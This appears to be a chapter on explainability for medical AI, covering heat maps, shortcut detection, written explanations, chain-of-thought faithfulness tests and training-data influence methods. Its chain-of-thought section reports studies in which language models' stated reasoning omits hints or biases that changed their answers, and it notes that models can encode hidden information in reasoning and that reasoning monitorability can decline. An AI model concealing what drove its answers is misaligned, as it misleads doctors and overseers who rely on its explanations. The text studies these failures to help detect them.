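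Grad-CAM can locate a cat in a photograph, but Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that its coarse heat map leaves it unclear why the network called it a tiger cat. They developed guided Grad-CAM, which adds fine detail and shows the cat's stripes. But Adebayo and colleagues found that guided Grad-CAM's output hardly changes when the network's weights are randomized, so it is poor evidence that the network used the stripes, even though they are in the photograph.

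Editing the image is a more direct test. If erasing the tube lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, while erasing the opacity lowers it only to 0.85, the network relies mainly on the tube for this patient. The edits have to look realistic, because the network may react to an obvious patch. Even realistic edits don't show why the network treats a tube as evidence of pneumonia. To find out, the developers would have to look at the training data, where perhaps most patients with tubes had already received the diagnosis.

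### Shortcuts in COVID-19 models

A heat map can be informative when it highlights a clearly wrong location. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 accurately from chest radiographs. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way, using 408 COVID-positive images from scientific publications and websites and more than 112,000 negative images from a single American hospital. The networks could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease.

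The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Heat maps suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but frequently highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, which had different styles in the two sources. They also highlighted arrows and the edges of the image. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* reports a similar case, in which a Grad-CAM map showed a COVID-19 model relying heavily on the letter "R". The paper suggests the marker may have been more common on certain machines, or on images of patients lying face down.

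DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images to check what the maps suggested. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative radiograph, the model's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. These changes were significantly larger than those from swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive radiographs, raised the odds by a factor of about 700.

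This is the best case for heat maps in medicine. The drop in performance at other hospitals had already shown that something was wrong, but not that the markers were involved. DeGrave and colleagues add that tests at other hospitals can miss a shortcut that works there too, such as patient positioning. But the maps only raised suspicions, which the edited images then confirmed. The markers were also easy to recognise as shortcuts because they lay outside the lungs, whereas a shortcut inside the lungs, such as a tube, would have looked much more like a reason for the diagnosis.

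To find shortcuts that maps might miss, DeGrave and colleagues also trained a second kind of network to make negative radiographs look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the brightness of the image borders. Because this method changes the image itself, it can show what differs as well as where, though the classifier may not use every difference between the data sets. When the researchers tested this, the classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class.

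### Spotting wrong predictions with maps

Hospitals often display heat maps in the hope that a doctor will notice when a particular prediction is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the maps contain the information a doctor would need to do this. They examined 303,768 decisions by each of their two networks, using images from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were false positives, depending on the network and the site, so there were many errors to detect.

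Each map's concentration on the chest was scored as the share of its colour inside the chest region divided by the share of the image that the region covers. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the colour, the score is 1.5. For DenseNet-121 at NIH, a correct flag would score higher than a wrong one 48% of the time using the Grad-CAM maps, where guessing would give 50%. Using the network's own confidence, measured as the distance of its output from the flagging threshold, the figure was 65%. In Hanoi, it was 62% for the maps and 69% for confidence.

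Combining the heat maps with confidence didn't help detect wrong flags. At NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong after accounting for confidence, so the combined detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with concentrated maps were more often right, and adding the maps made the detector worse. Both networks had passed the weight-randomization test, so their maps depended on what the networks had learned.

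Chapagai and colleagues also tried keeping only half of DenseNet-121's flags. In Hanoi, keeping the half with the highest confidence cut the share of false flags from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heat maps cut it only to 50%. At NIH, keeping the half with the most concentrated heat maps was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

Their measure only checks whether the colour falls on the chest, so it is much cruder than a radiologist's judgement. A map centred on the wrong lung would score well. A radiologist might catch that mistake but, like the software, would have difficulty spotting a wrong prediction when the map is in the right place.

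## Written explanations

A written explanation can specify whether a network responded to an opacity or a tube, which a radiologist can't determine from a bright patch over the lung. Whether the explanation accurately describes what the network did depends on how it was produced. Software can put computed scores into words, a second model can learn to imitate explanations that people have written, or a language model can generate reasons for its own answer.

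### Putting scores into words

The simplest written explanation is a template with blanks. For the triage patient, a template could turn the SHAP scores into "Compared with the average patient in this department, low oxygen added 0.36 to the risk and age added 0.16." The numbers come directly from the calculation, so the sentence is as faithful to the model as the scores are.

Templates become unwieldy when SHAP scores dozens or hundreds of features. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) therefore used GPT-4 to write short narratives from SHAP values and counterfactuals. Unlike a template, a language model can misstate a score, so someone has to check the narrative against the table of scores.

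*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) automates this comparison. One language model extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the narrative. The software compares them with the SHAP table and sends any mismatches back for revision. Suppose the triage patient's narrative reads "Her age was the main reason for the high score, and her oxygen saturation of 88% added to it." The signs and the value are right, but the ranks are wrong, because oxygen saturation scored higher than age.

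A narrative that passes this check is faithful to the table, but as *How good is my story?* (2024) points out, it is faithful to the model only if the table is. Readers also can't use the table to verify anything the language model adds from general knowledge, such as a medical reason why low oxygen is dangerous.

Language models copy a feature's value more reliably than they report its direction, meaning whether it raised or lowered the prediction. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), every model stated at least 90% of feature values correctly on every data set. Directions were hardest to get right in the German credit data, mainly because three facts that counted in an applicant's favour, including having no checking account, sound like drawbacks. The smaller models made more of these mistakes.

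This kind of error would be serious in medicine. If a language model described asthma as a risk factor in the pneumonia example, the explanation would sound more sensible but hide the pattern a doctor most needs to see.

*NEURON* (2026) presents a clinical system that turns SHAP scores into written narratives. The narratives scored 0.807 on a set of human-aligned criteria, against 0.558 for the SHAP output itself, and covered features that made up 94% of the total SHAP score. The higher score is evidence that the narratives are plausible, but only trials with physicians can establish whether such text improves their decisions.

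### Imitating human explanations

Lipton warned in 2016 that a model trained to match human explanations, as in his game-playing example, may produce plausible text that does not faithfully describe the system's decisions. He notes that people also give misleading explanations, and that citing "leadership" or "originality" in college admissions has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

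An early image system had the same weakness. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that named the species of a bird in a photograph and wrote a reason for its answer. In the paper's opening example, the reason given for "western grebe" is a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye.

The system had two parts. A classifier identified the species, and a second network received the predicted species and the classifier's internal description of the photograph, then wrote a sentence word by word. The data set had 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with five human descriptions of each photograph. Training made the following quantity as small as possible:

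L − λ · (average of R)

L measures how badly the network predicts the words of the human descriptions. R is the probability that a separate text classifier assigns to the correct species from the generated sentence alone, and λ is the weight of this reward. R favours distinguishing details, so "red eye" gets a higher reward than "black feathers" if few species have red eyes.

Neither L nor R measures how the image classifier reached its prediction. If the classifier had recognised grebes by the water around them, training would still have favoured a sentence about the red eye. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledged this and distinguished "introspection" explanations, which describe how a model determines its output, from "justification" explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output. They chose justification because it may be more useful to people who don't know how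 image networks work.

Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences that five versions of the system produced for 91 photographs. The full system had the best average rank, 2.78. A version that never received the photograph, and so produced the same sentence for every bird of a species, came a close second with 2.92.

The researchers also gave the system wrong labels. When they labelled a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole as painted buntings, the sentences included colours that weren't in the photographs, so some of the evidence given for the label came from the label itself. A radiology system of this design could likewise mention a typical sign of pneumonia because the classifier had predicted pneumonia, even if the sign wasn't on the scan.

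### Reasons before and after the answer

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. A reason written after the answer therefore can't have influenced the answer, although the answer can influence the reason. The reason may still be correct, but the order of writing gives no assurance that it is.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer, called a chain of thought, becomes part of the input for the answer. Given a question x, the model first draws the reasoning c from P(c | x) and then the answer y from P(y | x, c). The reasoning can therefore influence the answer, which an explanation written afterwards can't do. But y also depends directly on x, so something in the question can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

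Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought. They usually write a chain of thought, then a reply with a short explanation. A doctor who sees only the reply is reading an explanation written after the reasoning. Madsen and colleagues describe models that produce both a prediction and an explanation as an emerging approach to interpretability, and warn researchers not to assume that the explanations are faithful.

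### Adding a hint

One way to test a written explanation is to add something that could influence the model's answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. Researchers ask the same question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer. Among the cases where the answer changed to the hinted one, they count how often the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced this approach, using cues such as an answer attributed to an expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these cues systematically influenced the answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

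*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example inspired by that work. GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and picked the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still picked the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

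In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six types of hint. Young reports that when a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it in only 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young then used the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and graduate-level science. Hints changed a model's answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used per token explained little of this difference.

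The rate also depended on how the text was judged. It was 69.7% overall when one language model, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer. It was 82.6% with a method that accepted any text containing keywords such as "professor said" and sent the rest to a panel of three language models.

| Hint pointing to the wrong answer | Single judge | Keywords, then panel |
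|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question marks this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor hint suggests that the reasoning almost always mentioned the professor but often gave a different reason for the answer. A reader could easily think the model had considered the professor's view and reached the same conclusion independently.

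For DeepSeek-R1, the single judge's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference. These figures do not show that reasoning models became twice as faithful between the two studies. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) also finds that faithfulness depends on how the cue reaches the model.

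In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time and in the final reply about 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A hospital that stores only the replies would lose most mentions of the hint.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a similar test on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, GPT-5 chose the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the wrong hint 51% of the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never did.

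Choosing the hinted answer isn't necessarily a fault, since a user who states the correct answer may expect the model to accept it. Failing to acknowledge the hint is harder to excuse. But Claude chose the wrong hinted answers about as often as the other models did, so acknowledging the hint revealed its influence but didn't make the answers safer to rely on.

### What an omission shows

Suppose a language model reads the triage patient's notes and recommends observation. When the notes also contain "A senior colleague would admit her", the model recommends admission "because her oxygen is low". If repeated runs rule out chance variation, the colleague's opinion affected the recommendation, and the explanation left it out.

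Low oxygen may still have affected the recommendation, despite the omission. The model might recommend admission only when both a patient has low oxygen and a colleague favours admission. "Because her oxygen is low" would then be true but incomplete. To test whether oxygen mattered, the researchers would have to change the reading to normal, keep the colleague's opinion the same, and run the model again.

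It also doesn't show that the written reasoning played no part. The colleague's opinion may have led the model to write about the low oxygen, and that text may then have led to the recommendation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is a fair defence if the reader wants to know which written steps produced the answer, but it doesn't help the male applicant for the nursing job, who needs to know what made the model favour the woman's skills.

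An omission isn't evidence that a model intended to hide something. Young interprets the gap between models' reasoning and their replies as models "systematically" suppressing what they recognise internally. But the replies are usually much shorter than the reasoning, so they leave out many things. A better test of suppression would be to ask the model directly what had influenced its answer.

Tests with planted hints can't show how often explanations omit important influences in ordinary use, because most questions contain no such hint. How often a model acknowledges a hint can also depend on the type of hint. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles. Its reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

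A model can mention a hint without being influenced by it. For example, it can write "the professor suggests B" and then choose B for unrelated reasons. Only comparing its answers with and without the hint can establish that the hint mattered.

### Editing the reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by changing the text and letting the model continue from there. Suppose a model works out a drug dose by writing "5 mg per kg for 70 kg is 350 mg, split into two doses", and answers 175 mg. A researcher changes 350 to 250. If the answer becomes 125 mg, the model used the written number. If it stays at 175 mg, either the model didn't need the written number or it corrected the error, and the researcher can't tell which from this edit alone.

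A related test is to cut the reasoning short. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after twenty, the other nineteen weren't necessary for that answer. Lanham and colleagues used both tests on Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Young reports that how much the answers depended on the reasoning varied substantially between tasks.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test of whether models disclose the effect of edits to their reasoning. The researchers inserted a thought telling the model to leave an expected item out of its answer. In one example, the thought was to avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. As the title indicates, the reasoning affected the outputs, but the models' explanations left out its influence. A model's explanation of an answer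 can therefore omit reasoning that helped cause it.

Another approach edits the question instead of the reasoning, removing facts that the reasoning cites. Afolabi and colleagues had the models quote the part of the question behind each reasoning step, then masked one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six mostly smaller models with 150 medical questions. Removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

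The other cited facts may still have influenced the answers despite these low figures. Suppose a model flags a patient if either of two blood tests is abnormal. When both are abnormal, removing either result alone leaves the flag in place, although the model uses both. Exam questions, similarly, often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on the influence of the facts.

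They also report that removals improved predictions more often than harming them, and they take this as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. The comparison is misleading because they calculated the two rates on very different numbers of questions. GPT-5 originally answered 92 questions correctly and 8 incorrectly. The published figures imply that a typical removal made about 5% of the correct answers wrong and about a third of the incorrect answers right, so GPT-5 lost roughly five correct answers and gained roughly three. Average accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

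Matton and colleagues have a more informative measure because it compares all the facts in a question. A second language model edits the question to remove or change one fact. The researchers collect 50 responses to each version and calculate two numbers for each fact:

- its effect, which is how much the distribution of answers changes when the fact changes
- its mention rate, which is how often the explanations imply that the fact influenced the answer

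The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two lists. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly cite the facts with large effects, and close to 0 if there is no relationship.

On 30 medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. These are old models and the estimates are very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude. The individual cases are more useful. One question described a 19-year-old with signs of an eating disorder who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations and always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

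The omission here is more worrying than in a hint test, because nobody added the influence deliberately. A doctor checking the explanation would have looked at the blood pressure and pulse, but a mistake in recording the patient's mental state could have changed the recommendation.

### When the answer needs the reasoning

The best argument for treating a chain of thought as evidence of how a model reached its answer is that hard problems require it. A language model performs a limited number of successive calculations for each piece of text. If a problem needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later. Those results are then part of how it reached the answer, as when the altered dose of 250 mg leads to an answer of 125 mg.

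The opposing argument is that a chain of thought is not a record, because the hint tests found influences that it left out. These tests don't refute the claim that a long calculation has to pass through the text. Choosing option B because a hint recommends it takes almost no calculation, so the model doesn't need to write anything about the hint. The tests therefore measure omissions where the written text is least necessary. However, a hint or a bias can still influence an answer when the text shows all the other steps.

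Weak evidence supports the argument from difficulty. Bolla and colleagues found that removing a cited concept changed the answer more often on hard questions. But they had only 23 hard questions, and they defined difficulty by how often the models answered correctly. A model that is unsure may change its answer after almost any edit. Consistent with this, removals changed incorrect answers about twice as often as correct ones, and had less effect when a model gave consistent answers.

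Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, people may still misread it. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode information in a chain of thought in ways a human reader wouldn't notice. Many medical questions may not need much written reasoning. If a model can recognise a disease from a familiar combination of symptoms, it can give the diagnosis first and a textbook justification afterwards.

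A chain of thought is therefore better evidence for a dose calculation than for a diagnosis made by recognition. According to Young's summary, Baker and colleagues think that an imperfect chain of thought can still help people monitor a model if it correlates with the behaviour they are worried about. A written plan to cheat on a test is strong evidence of a problem, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that there is no problem.

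Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how useful a model's written reasoning is to an observer. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* that its newest model's written reasoning had become less monitorable.

Buyers can't easily compare models on faithfulness. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods, and Google DeepMind doesn't systematically include such tests in its safety reports. Mayne and colleagues, an outside group, have tested 18 leading models, which suggests that a common test is feasible.

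A hospital could run a similar test using hints already in its patients' records. A referral letter often gives a suspected diagnosis, which could influence a language model much as the professor's opinion did. Staff could submit the same cases with and without the suspected diagnosis, count how often the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the letter.

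## Similar cases and influential training examples

A hospital system can explain a prediction by showing the doctor an earlier patient from the training data. A caption such as "Compare patient 4127" could mean either that the earlier patient resembles the new one or that the earlier patient's record helped cause the prediction. Each claim requires its own calculation, and the most similar patient's record may have had almost no effect on the model.

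### Nearest-neighbour search

The software finds similar cases by measuring the distance between the new patient and every patient in the training set, then returning the closest few. The simplest measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two patients' feature values.

The triage patient is 75 and has an oxygen saturation of 88%. Suppose patient A was 76 with a saturation of 93%, and patient B was 90 with a saturation of 88%. In raw units, A is closer, at a distance of √(1² + 5²) = 5.1 compared with 15 for B. The typical spread in the counterfactual example was 15 years for age and 2 percentage points for saturation. If we divide each difference by that feature's spread, B is closer, at a distance of 1.0 compared with 2.5 for A.

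Neither distance depends on the model. If the records also included heart rate, which the triage model does not use, a difference in heart rate would still increase the distance between two patients. Poché and colleagues therefore consider that distances between inputs describe the data and reveal little about the model.

Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, proposed using the trained model itself to measure distance. In a neural network, this means comparing two patients' values in the last hidden layer, the list of numbers h(x) that the network calculates just before its output:

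d(x, x′) = ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

If the triage model were a network, its last hidden layer might hold three values, each 0 or 1, for "over 65", "low oxygen" and "both". The new patient and B would both have the values (1, 1, 1), and A would have (1, 0, 0).

| Past patient | Raw distance | Scaled distance | Distance in the last hidden layer | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: aged 76, saturation 93% | 5.1 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.30 |
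| B: aged 90, saturation 88% | 15 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 |

A 66-year-old with a saturation of 91% and a 95-year-old with a saturation of 70% would also be at distance zero. This is faithful to the model, which gives them all 0.80, but few doctors would consider these patients similar.

Other methods use the model's feature scores to find similar cases. *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning* (2019) applies a network's feature weights to the search, so that features with more weight in the network count for more. A later method treats two cases as similar if their attributions (heat maps or scores) are similar. Poché and colleagues caution that such similarity measures may reflect the model no better than the attributions do, and that no approach has clearly proved best.

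For random forests, the tree-based measure that Yampolsky and colleagues use to find counterfactuals can also find similar cases. If two patients reach the same final group in 350 of 500 trees, their proximity is 0.7. A refined version also accounts for the number of training cases in each group, and weighting past outcomes by these proximities effectively recovers the forest's prediction. The weights show how past outcomes combine into the score, but not what the score would have been if a patient had been missing from the training data, because the trees might then have split differently.

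### What a similar case leaves unclear

A doctor who sees a similar case may not know how it is similar. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may think the colour matters when the model relies on the shape. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, also warn that users may not see why a retrieved case is relevant, and argue that software should select cases for how well they explain. For patient B, a caption such as "also over 65 with low oxygen" would help, though it is a feature explanation attached to a record.

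The retrieved case may also have a different prediction. If the new patient scores 0.51 and her nearest neighbour scores 0.49, the model flags only one of them. Poché and colleagues consider this confusing, because a similar case should reassure the user. But hiding the case would be worse, since the doctor can see from it that the prediction is borderline. The display could instead label the case as a counterfactual.

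A past patient also has an actual outcome, which may differ from the model's prediction. "Patient B deteriorated" is evidence about patients like B, while "the model also scored patient B at 0.80" is evidence about the model. If a display shows only one of these, the doctor may assume the other.

Finally, the nearest case may not be near, as with real counterfactuals, so the distance should appear with the record.

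Lipton points out that similar cases can still help with a diagnosis without revealing how the model works. A doctor may learn something from B's treatment even if B's record never affected the model, but she shouldn't take that record as the reason for the score.

### Removing a case and retraining

The direct way to measure a training case's influence is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models' predictions for the new patient. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining.

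Suppose a model has three training cases, with outcomes of 2, 4 and 12, and always predicts their mean, which is 6. Without the 12, it would predict 3, so removing that case lowers the prediction by 3. Removing the 4 raises it by only 1.

This is easy for three numbers, but a hospital with 20,000 training records would have to train 20,000 models. At an hour each, that would take more than two years on one machine. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics that requires no retraining. It calculates how the model's parameters would begin to shift if one case counted slightly more or less, then extrapolates to removing the case altogether. For a training case z and a new case x, the estimate is

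change in loss on x ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- **L** is the loss, a measure of how badly the model fits a case.
- **∇L(z)** is the gradient of the training case's loss with respect to the parameters. It measures how hard the case pulls on the model, and is zero if the model already fits the case perfectly.
- **H**, the Hessian, is the average curvature of the loss over all the training cases. Where curvature is high, the other cases hold the parameters firmly in place, so multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, reduces the effect.
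- **∇L(x)** measures how much a shift in the parameters would change the loss on the new case.
- **1/n** is the weight of one case among n.

If the result is positive, removing z would make the model fit x worse, so z was helpful. To estimate the change in the prediction instead of the loss, we replace ∇L(x) with the gradient of the prediction.

The mean model has one parameter, its prediction θ = 6. With a loss of ½(θ − z)², the gradient for a training case is θ − z and the curvature is 1. The gradient of the prediction is also 1, so the estimated change is (6 − z)/3.

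| Case removed | New prediction | Actual change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | +2 | +1.33 |
| 4 | 7 | +1 | +0.67 |
| 12 | 3 | −3 | −2 |

The estimates are all a third too small, because the actual change is (6 − z)/2. With n cases, the estimate has divisor n and the actual change has divisor n − 1, so with 1,000 cases the error is only 0.1%. Even with three cases, the shortcut ranks them correctly by influence. The case nearest the prediction, 4, has the least influence, and the outlier has the most.

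For a new patient, nobody knows the true outcome yet, so the software can't calculate the loss against it. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the model's prediction instead. A positive score means that removing the training example would lower the model's confidence in that prediction.

### Influence without resemblance

Koh and Liang compared training images' influence on a prediction with their resemblance to the test image. They used two models that classified photographs as dogs or fish, trained on 900 images of each. One model mostly compared pixels, and training images that looked very different from a test image had almost no influence on its prediction. The other was the Inception v3 network, with only its top layer retrained. For one test photograph of a fish, some of the most helpful training images were dogs,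 even though the network represented them very differently from the fish, so a nearest-neighbour search would be unlikely to return them.

They also tested whether influence could trace an error to its source. They trained a model to predict readmission using records of diabetic patients from more than 100 American hospitals. Only 24 of the patients were under 10, and three of those had been readmitted. The researchers deleted the records of 20 children who had not been readmitted, leaving three readmissions among four children. The retrained model made wrong predictions for many children in the test set.

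For one of these errors, each of the four remaining children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. The problem would not have been obvious from the model's coefficients, because 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. A search for similar patients might also have found the four children, but it couldn't have shown that they caused the error. However, the researchers had introduced this fault deliberately, and the model was a logistic regression, for which the shortcut works well.

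### Fragile estimates in deep networks

The formula assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point, and that training has reached it. Deep networks usually meet neither condition. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes for the 100 most influential images in an image network with only about 2,600 parameters.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested larger networks. For each test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence and compared the estimates with the results of retraining. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 with the small network but 0.22 with ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On small colour photographs, the correlations were 0.63 with the VGG13 network and 0.36 with ResNet-50.

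The estimates also depended on how the researchers had trained the network. On a small data set of flower measurements, the rank correlation was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 for one trained without it. Even within one network, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 for different test images. So even if the estimates had been reliable for other patients, a doctor couldn't assume they were reliable for her current patient.

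On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. But the retraining results were themselves unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more passes through the data without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, which could hide the effect of removing one photograph. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues later re-examined how researchers validate the estimates and noted that the reason for the fragility remained unclear.

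### The reply that influence functions answer another question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the estimates are fairly accurate, but for a different quantity. They trace the mismatch with retraining to five sources:

1. Retraining starts from scratch and may settle on a different solution, while influence functions start from the trained model.
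2. For deep networks, the software adds a term to H so that it can be inverted, and this keeps the parameters close to their current values.
3. Developers often stop training early. Retraining then includes the effect of training for longer as well as the effect of removing the case.
4. The formula extrapolates in a straight line.
5. The software only approximates H⁻¹.

The last two are errors, and in most of the networks they were much smaller than the other three. The first three change the question. Bae and colleagues define the quantity that influence functions do approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), as the parameters θ that minimise

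(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here θˢ are the current parameters and f gives the model's outputs. The first term penalises changes to the outputs for the training cases, the second rewards fitting z less well, and the third penalises moving far from the current parameters. The PBRF therefore describes the current model after it has partly unlearned the case z, with as little other change as possible.

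The researchers removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, and correlated the estimated changes in test loss with three versions of the actual change. These are the results for networks trained on handwritten digits:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
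| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Most randomly chosen examples probably have tiny effects, which may be why the correlations with retraining are even worse than those of Basu and colleagues, who selected influential examples. The match with the PBRF is also imperfect, with a rank correlation of only 0.52 for LeNet.

The reply shows that influence functions are still useful for some purposes. Bae and colleagues show that the PBRF can identify mislabelled examples, and a developer looking for bad records doesn't need to know exactly what retraining would do. But influence functions for deep networks aren't reliable enough to justify telling a doctor that the score would have been lower if the hospital had never treated patient 4127.

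### Tracing influence through training

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, a method that measures how much each training case reduced the loss on the new case during the actual training run. It does not try to determine what another training run would have produced.

Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, each meant to fit some training cases better. If each step uses a single case z, the ideal score for z is the total fall in the loss on x during the steps that used z. These scores add up to the total fall in the loss on x over training, much as SHAP scores add up to a prediction minus a baseline.

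Recording every step would be impractical, so TracIn uses checkpoints, copies of the parameters that developers save during training. With parameters θᵢ and step size ηᵢ at checkpoint i, the score is

TracIn(z, x) = Σ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(x, θᵢ)

Suppose the mean model is partly trained and predicts 5, the new case has an outcome of 8, and the step size is 0.01. The gradient is 5 − 8 = −3 for the new case and 5 − 12 = −7 for the training case with an outcome of 12. The score is 0.01 × (−7) × (−3) = 0.21, close to the actual fall in loss of 0.208. Because the score is positive, Pruthi and colleagues call this training case a proponent. The training case with an outcome of 2 has a gradient of 3 and a score of −0.09. It is an opponent, because learning from it moves the prediction away from 8.

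TracIn has an advantage over leave-one-out retraining when the data contain near-copies. If a hospital has stored the same unusual admission twice, removing one copy may not change the prediction, so leave-one-out retraining can give both copies a score near zero. TracIn assigns influence to both because the network learned from both.

To test TracIn, Pruthi and colleagues gave 10% of a set of training photographs wrong labels, then ranked every photograph by its influence on its own loss. A mislabelled image tends to be an outlier that the network learns to fit only from training steps on that image. More than 80% of the mislabelled images were in the top fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with less than half for influence functions. This is good evidence that TracIn helps to clean data, but the test didn't measure whether removing a high-scoring image would change a prediction.

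The approximation has several weaknesses. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that networks in practice learn from batches of cases, so the ideal version is unrealistic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that using only selected checkpoints may make the scores less accurate. According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), outliers with very large gradients can receive exaggerated scores. A hospital that buys a finished model may also have no checkpoints.

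### Attribution for large language models

Language models have revived interest in these methods, which researchers now call training data attribution. For these models, the training examples are documents and the prediction is generated text. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) groups the methods by whether they approximate the Hessian, compress the gradients, follow the course of training, or retrain models on random subsets of the data.

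The standard test of such methods is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data and train a model on each. They then predict each model's output by adding up the attribution scores of the documents in its subset. If four documents score 3, 2, 1 and 0 for an answer, a model trained on the first two should favour that answer more than one trained on the last two. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs.

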